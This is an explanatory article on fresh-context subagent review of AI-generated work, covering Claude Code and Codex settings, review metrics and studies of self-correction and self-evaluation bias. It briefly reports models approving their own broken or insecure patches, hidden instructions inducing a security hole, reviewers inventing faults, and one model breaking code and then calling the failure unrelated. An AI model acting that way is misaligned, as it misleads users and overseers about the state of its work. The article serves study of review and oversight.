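# Fresh-context subagent review of AI-generated work: whether it catches errors, and what it costs under API billing and subscription plans

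## What a fresh-context review is and the two ways it is paid for

In a fresh-context review, a second instance of a model checks finished work by a large language model without the conversation that produced it, and lists the faults it finds. Most of the tools for this come from programming, but the method works the same way on a plan, an essay or a proof.

Suppose someone spends an afternoon with a model writing a Python function that counts business days in Korea. They discuss which holidays to skip, change the input format twice and abandon one design for another before the model reports that the function is finished. One line treats a date as a weekend only if `weekday()` returns 6 or more. Python numbers the days from Monday as 0, so Saturday is 5, and the function counts every Saturday as a working day. The user now opens a second instance and pastes in the function with a short request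 for a review. That instance has no record of the afternoon and has to work out from the code alone what the line does. We need evidence to tell whether it would catch the Saturday bug more often than the first instance, and whether the review is worth what it costs.

The afternoon is fictional, but the bug comes from *Cross-Context Review* (2026), in which Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of model-written work to count how many a reviewer would find.

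A model instance answers from its context, which is all the text before its answer: instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies, the files it has opened and the output of commands it has run. Models read and write this text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. A session (OpenAI's term is "thread") is one continuous conversation, and the production session is the one that produced the work. The work, whether code, a plan, a document or a proof, is called the artifact. A subagent is a separate instance that a main instance starts. It works in its own context and returns a result. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *Subagents* that a coding agent that uses one in effect sends out a fresh copy of itself with a new prompt. A fresh-context review can also be done without a subagent, by giving a copy of the artifact to a model in a new chat window.

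### The four steps

In Song's version, the procedure starts with a production phase, in which a user and a model make the artifact and the session fills up with instructions, revisions and decisions. The user then exports the final artifact without the conversation. For code, the natural export is a diff, a file listing the lines that a change adds and removes. *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives two commands for exporting and reviewing a diff. `git diff --staged > /tmp/change.diff` writes the diff to a file, and `claude -p`, followed by a review prompt and the file's path, starts a new instance that reads it.

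In the review phase, the new instance gets the artifact and a standard prompt. Song's prompt has five questions. Are the facts and numbers right? Does the piece contradict itself? Would it work in its intended setting? Could its readers misunderstand it? Is anything important missing? For each problem, the reviewer gives a location, a description, a type, a severity and a suggested fix.

The last step is integration, when the findings are used to revise the artifact, either in the production session or in a new one. A subagent makes this step easy because the production session receives the findings directly and can make repairs and request another review without the user copying text between windows. Somebody still has to decide which findings deserve a repair. Anthropic warns in its best-practices guide for the coding agent Claude Code that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report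 some even when the work is sound. It recommends telling the reviewer to flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. A user can go through the four steps once at the end of a task or at several stages, for instance on a plan before any code exists.

### What crosses over and what stays behind

The reviewer always receives the artifact. It may also receive the user's original request, which changes what it can check. A reviewer with only the business-day function can detect that it mishandles Saturdays, but cannot determine whether the user wanted public holidays left out. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, calls withholding the request "information restriction" and treats it as a separate choice from starting with a clean context. The reviewer can also receive a plan. For a check against a plan, Anthropic advises naming the work, the plan and what counts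 as a finding. Test results can be included too, preferably as raw command output.

The reviewer does not receive the first instance's reasoning, the options it tried and rejected, the tradeoffs it weighed, or any earlier statements by the model or the user that part of the work was good. Proponents hope that without this material the reviewer will judge the work more independently. The obvious drawback is that a reviewer with no record of the rejected options may recommend one of them.

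UT Austin's slides advise passing on the artifact itself, never a summary, because each round of summarizing tends to lose source links, qualifiers and open questions first. This matters particularly for subagents, because the main instance usually writes the message that hands over the task. If that message asks for a check of "this function, which now handles weekends correctly", the subagent receives the production session's verdict despite its fresh context.

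Nor is a fresh context an empty one. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists what an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with:

- its own system prompt (standing instructions for that subagent) and some details of the computing environment
- the task message from the main instance
- the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which teams keep rules for Claude
- a snapshot of the state of the code repository
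- the full text of any "skills", or reusable instructions, that its definition names

The reviewing subagent lacks the conversation history, the files that the main instance has already read, and the notes in Claude's automatic memory. Users can also keep out most CLAUDE.md files by setting `omitClaudeMd` to true in the subagent's definition. A reviewer with permission to search the project can still open whatever the production session saved there, including planning notes that argue the work is sound.

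Only the subagent's final message goes back to the main instance. The main instance may summarize that message in its own reply, according to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude Code. A user who wants to read the review itself should ask for it word for word.

### Subagents that inherit the conversation

Claude Code has a type of subagent called a fork, which starts with the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as its parent. Users start one with the command `/subtask`, and in current versions Claude can also start one unprompted. A fork told to review the business-day function would have the whole afternoon's conversation in its context, so this would be a same-session review in a separate window. Because a fork's opening text is identical to its parent's, it benefits from prompt caching, in which the provider stores text it has already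 processed and charges a fraction of the normal price to read it again. Anthropic notes that a fork therefore costs less than a fresh subagent for tasks that need the same context, but a review that needs only the artifact isn't one of those tasks.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appears to give subagents the parent's history by default. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*, this is controlled by a setting called `fork_turns`. The default value, "all", copies the parent's history, "none" copies nothing, and an intermediate setting copies only the most recent turns. Users on OpenAI's forum reported the same default in a thread titled *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*. One found that 360 subagents started from a long session used 2.6 times as much as 352 started from a new one. Another looked through the source code and reported that the copy omits some records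 of reasoning and tool calls but keeps the rest of the retained conversation. These are practitioners' accounts of a tool that changes often, so it is safer to set the value explicitly than to rely on the default. Vaughan adds that Codex does not allow a full-history subagent to have its own role or model, so a specialized reviewer has to start with less than the full history.

Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes a coding agent that starts a fork whenever a call doesn't specify a subagent type. Anthropic's developer kit starts a fresh, general-purpose subagent in the same case. So users can't tell from the word "subagent" alone whether a review is independent of the production session.

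### Related kinds of check

Most people first try same-session review, asking the model that just finished the work whether it missed anything. Willison considers the main agent "perfectly capable" of reviewing its own output if it has tokens to spare. On that view, subagents are mainly useful for saving space in the main context.

Cross-model review is fresh-context review by a different model from the one that produced the work. In Claude Code, a custom subagent uses the main conversation's model by default, so a user who wants a different model has to select it. In the multi-agent mode of OpenAI's API, all subagents use the model of the original request, so a cross-model review would need a separate request. Song points out that comparisons between cross-model and same-model review are hard to interpret, because a different model may also be a better or worse reviewer, regardless of its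 independence.

A test runs the code and reports a pass or a failure, while a review is a written judgment, although a reviewer with the right tools can also run tests. One test with a Saturday date would reveal the business-day bug at almost no cost, but a test suite with no Saturday case would pass despite the bug. Most essays have no test suite at all.

The ways to ask for each check in the two best-documented tools are as follows.

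| Check | What the checker starts with | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session review | The whole production session | Ask in the same conversation | Ask in the same thread |
| Fresh-context review | The artifact and whatever the user adds | `/code-review`, or a request for a fresh subagent | `/review` in a new thread, or a subagent with `fork_turns` set to "none" |
| Cross-model review | The same, with a different model | Name another `model` in the reviewer's definition | Name another `model` in the reviewer's file |
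| Review by an inheriting subagent | A copy of the conversation | `/subtask` and the review request | A subagent with `fork_turns` set to "all" |
| Tests | The code, which the test runs | Ask Claude to run the test suite | Ask Codex to run the test suite |

Claude Code's `/code-review` uses a fresh subagent to look for bugs in the current diff. To review other work, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests the prompt "Use a subagent that does not see our previous discussion". `/clear` gives an equally clean start, but the user loses the conversation. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a `/review` command that can review uncommitted changes, a single commit or the diff against another branch, and that accepts custom instructions. Codex starts subagents when the user requests them or, according to OpenAI's newer documentation, when the project's instruction files contain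 such a request.

Users can define a reusable reviewer in a file. The sample reviewer in OpenAI's *Subagents* has its own model, read-only access to the code, and instructions to prioritize correctness, security and missing tests over style. Anthropic's basic example also has tools for reading and searching but none for editing, so it can report faults but not fix them.

### Counting what a review finds

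To compare reviewers, researchers put planted errors into an artifact, that is, mistakes made on purpose, and match each reviewer's findings against the list. Say the business-day function contains 5 planted errors, and a reviewer returns 4 findings, of which 2 are correct. Recall is the share of the known errors that the review found, here 2 of 5, or 40%. Precision is the share of the findings that match a known error, here 2 of 4, or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

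F1 = 2 × (0.50 × 0.40) / (0.50 + 0.40) ≈ 0.44, or 44%

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything. A reviewer that returned 40 findings, including all 5 errors, would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 12.5% and an F1 of only 22%.

The 2 findings that match no planted error count as false positives. But a model-written function may contain real bugs that nobody planted, and a reviewer that finds one loses precision. The matching is also rough. Song's program gives points when a finding lies within five lines of a planted error, shares keywords with its description or names the same type of error, and it counts a match above a fixed score. A correct description of the Saturday bug in unexpected words might get no credit. For both reasons, the absolute scores mean less than the differences between reviewers tested on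 the same artifacts with the same matching rule. F1 also ignores severity, so the Saturday bug, which Song rates as critical, counts as much as a minor one.

### The two ways of paying

Every review uses tokens, which users pay for under one of two schemes. Under API billing (an API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which software sends requests to a model), the user pays a list price for each token the model reads or writes, so every review adds to the bill. Under a subscription plan, the user pays a fixed monthly fee for usage up to an allowance. When the allowance runs out, the provider either blocks further use for a time or sells usage credits, which are prepaid usage beyond the plan. OpenAI sells Codex under both API billing and subscription plans, and Anthropic counts a subagent's requests toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. The marginal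 cost of a review is what one more review adds to the bill or displaces, and it differs between the schemes. A subscriber with allowance to spare pays nothing extra, whereas one close to the limit gives up some other use of the model. The API-equivalent value of a subscriber's tokens is their price at API rates, which is useful for comparing plans but can be far from what the review cost that person.

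According to UT Austin's slides, a review is worth running if the probability that the reviewer finds something new, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of the review. The payment scheme determines the review's cost, while the probability has to come from experiments.

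## Why a clean context might help: the proposed causes and the tests of each

The idea that a model needs an outside check predates subagents. In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues that year found no successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. According to Song, the survey traced the failure to error detection. Tyen and colleagues (2024) also found that models could fix an error once someone told them where it was, but couldn't find it themselves. This is a problem for self-review because a reviewer's job is mostly to find errors.

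These studies predate reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering and often double-check it as they go. Part of the earlier result no longer holds for these models.

Song blames the production session for the failure and offers four reasons: models overlook errors in their own text; they rate their own work leniently; they stick to early answers and go along with the user; and they get worse as the context fills up. Song's experiment did not measure these causes separately, but other researchers have tested most of them.

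### Errors in the model's own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. One of the easiest items asks for 1 + 1. In the external version, the user's message contains the question followed by "The answer is 3", and the model replies. In the internal version, "The answer is 3" stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui counted how often the model still reached the right answer and compared the two rates:

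blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the error's location made no difference. A value of 1 means the model never recovered from an error in its own reply, although it could recover from the same error in the user's message. Dividing by the external accuracy takes out the errors that the model lacked the knowledge to fix.

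The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. On grade-school math solutions with a planted mistake, mean accuracy was 88% when the mistake was in the user's message and 18% when it was in the model's own reply. On the trivial items, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% correctly when the mistake was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in the model's own reply.

Training data seems to explain much of this blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example conversations that developers use to fine-tune models. The typical example had none of these words in ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning-model output. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. The blind spot was small and sometimes negative in reasoning models, so avoiding it with a clean context should help those models little, at least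 in the form that Tsui tested.

That form differs from a review in two ways. The model continued from the error without being asked to check anything, and it hadn't made the error itself. Tsui ran a smaller test on mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made on their own and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these mistakes from the models' own text into a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

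In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing request by ending every prompt with the same instruction to audit the work. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They then counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim.

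They ran 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 trials per condition. In 10 of the combinations, at least one outside label raised the rejection rate significantly, and the most effective label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 40% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 53% to 93%. One of the two reasoning models already rejected the claim 77% of the time and showed no significant increase, while the other's rate rose from 53% to 83%.

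The final answers did not improve, because models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. That does no harm when a model is solving a problem, but if a reviewer silently corrects an error, the user doesn't learn of it. The design also makes the outside labels look more useful than they would be in a review, because the second copy points to the claim that needs checking, whereas a reviewer has to find it. In one model, part of the gain came from setting the claim apart with brackets or tags.

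Chen and colleagues found that the models adopted a wrong outside claim in at most 3.3% of trials, but a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed that resistance. A handoff message containing such an instruction could have the same effect.

### Leniency toward its own work

Researchers have studied two biases that could affect how a model reviews its own work, and a clean context can remove only one of them. Self-preference is a model's tendency to pick its own answer over another model's. If this happens because the model prefers its own style, a fresh instance will have the same preference. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favorably when the conversation shows that the model produced it. A new session removes that cue.

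Panickssery and colleagues made self-preference well known in 2024, when they found that models could recognize their own news summaries and tended to favor them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues reran that experiment and three others with a new control. A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell good answers from bad ones on that question. So they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor answer from another model, and counted only the difference as self-preference. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-7B favored its own inferior answer with a probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 points higher than for another model's inferior answer. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance under the control, but some bias remained. The 32-billion-parameter version of the same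 model still favored its own inferior answers by 11.9 points.

Code shows a similar pattern. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models could pick out their own solutions, and compared them with crude rules such as "choose the longer one". The models went by surface style, and the one clear case of self-preference, Claude Haiku's, disappeared under the controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did find self-preference, on medical questions. Eight models ranked the answers, and each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Neither the quality of the answer nor knowledge of who wrote it explained the gap. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the task, and where it exists, using a fresh instance of the same model does not remove it.

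The evidence on self-attribution bears more directly on fresh-context review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. The same model then rated each patch for correctness in the same reply, in the next turn, or in a new context where the patch appeared in the user's message. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply.

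The leniency fell mainly on broken patches, where it does the most harm. In another test, hidden instructions in the code had led the model to write a security hole, and a model judging its own patch was five times as likely to approve it. The bias often disappeared when another model had written the patch, even if the conversation presented it as the rater's own. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Reasoning models therefore still showed this bias, although Tsui's blind spot may have largely disappeared in them.

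I still wouldn't use 0.99 to predict how real reviews will perform, because a model can give a broken patch a low rating without locating the bug, and the conversations in the experiment were short.

Whether to tell a reviewer who made the work is a separate question. In Khullar's code tests, stating that the rater or another model had written the patch typically changed the average score by less than half a point out of ten. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a clearer effect in judgments of taste. Ten models scored sets of story ideas that they or other models had picked from a shared pool, so writing style could not reveal who had picked a set. Self-preference disappeared without labels once the analysis controlled for the quality of the picks and the severity of the judges. When labels were added, all ten judges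 scored sets marked "your own selection" higher than sets marked as another model's, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had picked them. Labels may matter more where there is no right answer to check against, but leaving authorship out of the request adds no expense in either case.

A model that misjudges its own work may still accept a correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke a formal instruction, such as a ban on commas, and used a program to confirm that a proposed edit fixed the fault. Models rejected valid fixes to their own drafts 15.3% of the time, while fresh models rejected the same fixes 20.4% of the time. The gap of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) shows no sign of defensiveness but doesn't rule out a modest effect. The fresh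 model always came from another family, so the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from differences in strictness between models. Still, the result gives some support to the common practice of returning a reviewer's findings to the production session for repair.

### Early answers and the user's opinions

Anchoring is the influence of early information on later judgments. In a long session, that information includes the model's own first attempts. Laban and colleagues split math problems into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. They traced large drops in performance to premature answers that the models kept relying on. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, used 48 of these problems to isolate the effect of the model's replies. Each model received the same user messages twice, once with its own earlier replies in the context and once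 without.

| Model | Solved with earlier replies | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

The differences are statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B but not for Llama-4 Scout. All three are small or old models, and they were solving problems rather than reviewing work. Deleting the replies also shortens the context, so the content of the replies may not explain the whole gain. With its old replies in the context, Mistral-7B often failed because it kept asking for more information after it had everything it needed, which has little to do with defending an answer.

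Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, has weaker support as a reason for a clean context. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on human ratings have this tendency. A new session removes any praise the user gave earlier, but a reviewer that finds an essay in the user's message may still assume the user wrote it. The low rate at which Chen's models adopted wrong outside claims is mildly reassuring, but those claims were about sums and logic puzzles, where flattery has little effect.

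### Long contexts

The last proposed cause is context length, which could weaken a review even without bias toward the work. Song estimates that the session that produced the work often holds more than 50,000 tokens, while a review of the artifact alone holds 5,000 or fewer. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long text, and Hong and colleagues (2025) found that performance fell with input length in 18 models.

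*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) examined how unrelated text in the context affects a model's checking. Five reasoning models attempted 400 olympiad-level math problems, presented both on their own and after a long passage of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% and its reasoning was half as long, while Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell only 2.5 points. In a closer analysis of Qwen3-32B, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the reasoning after it, where a model would normally double-check, shrank by 36%. Prompting for maximum effort did not restore the lost length.

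One of their experiments resembles a review. They took reasoning that models had produced after the Shakespeare passage, added "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the models continue with the passage either kept or removed. Gemma 4 31B reached 71.8% without the passage and 68.3% with it, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 69.3% without it and 68.5% with it. The reasoning under review was identical, so the differences come from the surrounding text, but they are small.

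Shakespeare is also easy to recognize as irrelevant, whereas a production history contains a lot that is relevant to the task. Şenol's second experiment used relevant history from 100-turn conversations that tracked budgets, stock and similar quantities. With the full history in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions got no harder. The replies remained fairly consistent and coherent, so a reader would have had little warning. When a short statement of the current figures replaced the history, accuracy stayed 52 to 59 points higher. A program had computed those figures, so they were guaranteed to be correct, unlike a summary written by the production session.

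### The same weights and less information

A fresh instance that hasn't seen the conversation may report a bug that isn't there, for example because it doesn't know the user said the office opens on Saturdays. Giving it the requirements reduces that risk, and Şenol's result with the short statement of figures suggests that a few correct facts can help a model more than the whole transcript.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a fresh instance has the same weights, the numbers set in training that store the model's knowledge. If the weights encode a false fact about Korean holidays, every new instance has the same false fact. The errors that remain in finished work are disproportionately of this kind, because the model made them and then failed to catch them. That would explain why Tsui's models corrected so few of their natural errors even from the outside. It also means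 that experiments with planted errors may overstate what a fresh review achieves, because a planted error need not match any gap in the model's knowledge. Stronger models may have the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports Li's finding that they correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models do, because their remaining errors are more deeply rooted.

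Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge passed wrong answers that matched its own mistakes and so overrated models weaker than itself. Two instances of one model have more in common than any of these pairs, though choosing the same wrong option is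 not quite the same as overlooking the same bug.

A short formula shows how much shared gaps cost. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of the errors, and let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses say nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same errors. With independent misses, both would overlook q × q of the errors. Correlation adds r times the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability q, which is q(1 − q):

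share missed by both = q² + r·q(1 − q)

For reviewers who each miss 60% of the errors, the formula gives:

| Correlation r | Missed by both | Found by at least one | Added by the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 64% | 24 points |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% | 12 points |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0 points |

If each reviewer misses a fraction q of the errors and their misses have correlation r, the second reviewer catches an additional (1 − r)·q(1 − q) of the errors. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the second reviewer's contribution compared with uncorrelated misses. The contribution is largest when each reviewer misses about half of the errors. It shrinks if both are very good, because the first leaves few errors to find, or if both are very poor, because the second catches few of those left.

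Some correlation would remain even between reviewers with nothing in common, because a missing requirement is harder for anyone to spot than a wrong number. Changing the model can reduce only the correlation that comes from shared weights. That part may be modest. In Song's count, 52.2% of findings overlapped between two fresh reviews by the same model, compared with 37% to 46% between reviews by different models.

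## Experiments comparing a fresh session with the original session

Song's *Cross-Context Review* measures what a clean context adds by having the same model review the same work with and without the session that produced it in context, and counting the errors found each way. The first version, from March 2026, reported a clear advantage for the fresh session. Song later audited the session records and excluded one run, and most of the advantage over ordinary self-review disappeared.

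### The design

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean from fixed prompts: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each artifact, one for each question in the review prompt. The Saturday bug is one of these 150 errors. Another is in a tutorial on login tokens, which signs two kinds of token with the same secret key.

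The same model then reviewed every artifact under four conditions:

- **Self-review:** the reviewer had the production conversation in its context.
- **Repeated self-review:** after one self-review, the user asked the model to check again in the same conversation, concentrating on parts it hadn't mentioned.
- **Subagent:** a new instance received the original request and the artifact.
- **Fresh session:** a new instance received the artifact alone.

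Song ran each condition three times on all 30 artifacts, for 360 reviews. On average, a fresh review found 1.4 of the five errors and reported 3.1 findings that matched none of them. Fresh reviews caught 48% of the false statements but only 13% of the errors that appear in real use.

### What one run changed

In the first version, the fresh session had a mean F1 of 28.6%, compared with 24.6% for self-review, 23.8% for the subagent and 21.7% for repeated self-review. All three differences were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.008, 0.004 and below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions were equal.) The run-by-run scores in the later audit contradict Song's claim that the ranking held in all three runs.

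| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Revised mean F1 | Adjusted p against fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% | – |
| Self-review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Subagent | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Repeated self-review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The fresh session ranked first only in run 1. Self-review ranked first in run 2, and the subagent in run 3. The original p-values came from run 1 alone.

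Song excluded the third self-review run because 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were unedited model output. It was also self-review's worst run, and excluding it raises self-review's mean to 27.1% and shrinks the fresh session's lead from 4.0 points to 1.5.

The revised analysis averages each artifact's scores over the available runs and compares the 30 averages between conditions. Because making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, it then applies the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. Only the p-value for the difference from repeated self-review stays below the usual threshold of 0.05.

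If the excluded run were included, the uncorrected p-value for self-review would be 0.021, and the corrected values for self-review and the subagent would both be about 0.04. The fresh session therefore beats all three alternatives with the suspect run included, but only repeated self-review without it.

In the first version's breakdown by severity, fresh reviews found 40% of the critical errors and self-reviews found 29%, but the self-review figure also includes the excluded run.

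The fresh session doesn't seem to have found different errors either. A fresh review and a self-review overlapped in 59.9% of their findings, slightly more than two fresh reviews did. The subagent, which also had a clean context but had the request as well, scored below self-review.

### The second look

The remaining finding is that a second look does better in a fresh session (28.6%) than in the original one (21.7%). Even this depends heavily on run 1, in which the fresh session led by 18.5 points. It led by 2.5 points in run 2 and trailed by 0.2 in run 3. The significance test treats the artifacts as 30 separate observations, so it doesn't account for anything that affected a whole run.

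The scoring also puts repeated self-review at a disadvantage. Repeated self-review had lower recall than a single self-review (22.7% against 28.3%), so Song seems to have scored only the second list, although the prompt had steered the model away from what it had already reported. A user would keep both the first and second lists, which together matched 53 of the 150 errors in run 1. Two fresh reviews together matched between 45 and 64, depending on which runs are combined.

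By that measure, two reviews in the original session found about as much as two fresh ones. The fresh session's clearer advantage is in precision, which was 31.5% against 21.0% for the original session. Someone who has already asked a model to check its work and wants another check should probably open a new session, mainly because there will be fewer findings to dismiss.

### Problems of measurement

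In run 1, which produced the fresh session's lead, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews were in English, while the other conditions' reviews were mostly in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the reviews' scores, because the matching program searches for keywords from Korean descriptions. The size of either effect is unknown.

The matching program can err in both directions. A match requires 2 points, and naming the exact line of an error earns 3, so a reviewer who criticizes a variable name on the line with the Saturday bug gets credit for finding the bug. A correct explanation in English that cites a nearby line may get no credit. Song did not check the matches by hand.

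Changing this program can affect F1 far more than changing the session. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), a follow-up study, added looser text matching and handling for Korean word endings. The F1 of a single fresh review rose from 28.6% to 37.6%, which Song attributes to the new program. This 9-point rise is six times the revised gap between the fresh session and self-review.

The results are hard to check independently because no raw model output exists for the 360 reviews. A Claude Code session copied the findings into files, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song also didn't record the prompts the reviewers actually received, so outsiders can't confirm how much production history the self-reviewers had. The audit describes the remaining records as unverified rather than clean.

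Finally, the program counted about three in four findings by the same-model reviewers as false positives, but some of these are probably real errors that nobody planted. *PROBE* (2026) illustrates how misleading such counts can be. It had coding agents search whole repositories and compared their findings with the bugs maintainers later fixed. No agent exceeded 8.1% precision, although the bugs they reported were generally real. Even a perfect bug finder would have reached an estimated 26% to 47% precision, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs after the comparison period ends.

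The absolute scores are also a poor guide to how well current reviewers perform. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in a set of code changes from GitHub within its first five findings. This figure can't be compared directly with the 27.1% recall because the tasks and scoring differ too much.

### More rounds of fresh review

The follow-up study tested whether a second round improves a fresh review. It used the same artifacts, errors and model, but had no same-session condition, and nearly all the reviews were in Korean. After one fresh review, another instance reviewed the artifact in one of three versions of the test. It received the artifact with the first reviewer's questions, the artifact with those questions and answers from an instance playing the author, or the artifact alone. In the artifact-only version, Song pooled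 the two reviewers' lists.

| Procedure | Errors found, of 5 | False positives | Repeats of errors already found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Second round with the artifact only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

The round with questions and answers raised recall from 52.9% to 60.7% but produced 62% more false positives. Song suggests that a reviewer under pressure to report something starts to invent faults once it has found the easy ones. In a pilot, reviewers also criticized the author's answers instead of the artifact. Revising the prompt to forbid this reduced false positives only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

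Song concludes that one round is best. That follows if F1 is the goal, but the study's precision score also falls when a reviewer reports the same error twice, and it falls most when two reviews' lists are pooled. A user could merge the repeats. Without the repeats, precision recalculated from the averages is about 34% for one review and 24% for two independent ones, and the gap in F1 shrinks from 11 points to about 6.

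The second independent review still found only 0.43 new errors per artifact and produced 4.47 false positives. A user would have to dismiss about ten false positives for each new error, which may be worthwhile for payment software but not for a slide deck. Song ran this condition only once.

Keeping only the findings that at least two of three fresh reviews agreed on gave an F1 of 39.3%, the best in the study but only 1.7 points above a single review. Voting this way also discards any real error that only one reviewer notices.

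### Independent comparisons in code and graphics

Other researchers mostly agree that models judge their own work more strictly in a separate context. But few of their experiments isolate the effect of the context, and they measure ratings or final results rather than how many errors a reviewer finds.

In the closest independent comparison, by Khullar and colleagues, models distinguished working patches from broken ones better in a new context than in the conversation that had produced the patches. The researchers found similar leniency toward the models' own actions outside code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

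These results may also explain why Song found so little difference. The bias that Khullar and colleagues measured was strongest for work the model had just generated. Song's errors came from separate sessions, so the production conversation contained no reasoning that supported them. That conversation was probably also short, because the artifacts came from fixed prompts. A fresh session might help more than Song's scores suggest when a long conversation contains the model's arguments for its own mistake. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but they could understate this advantage.

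*VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in computer graphics. In its system, a generator edits programs for the 3D tool Blender until the rendered scene resembles a target image. A verifier compares the two images and suggests changes, starting each time with a clean context. When the generator and verifier shared one memory instead, errors in the final images rose by 12.7% on a measure of overall resemblance and by 23.7% on a pixel-by-pixel measure, across 280 tasks using GPT-5.6-luna. Sharing memory may also change what the generator sees, so the verifier's context may not account for the whole difference.

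The company Imbue tested coding agents that wrote, reviewed and repaired code, with a separate session for each stage (*How AI code review can make correct code worse*, 2026). The mean test score did not change significantly, and more than 70% of the trials kept the same score, although some repairs improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure.

Imbue also ran its reviewer on 15 solutions that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in 8 of them, mostly requests for more tests, and one of the resulting repairs broke working code. In another case, a reviewer asked only for more tests of a correct fix to color handling. A weaker model added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, then said the failure it had caused was unrelated. Telling the repairing model to skip anything it was unsure about prevented the worst of this damage.

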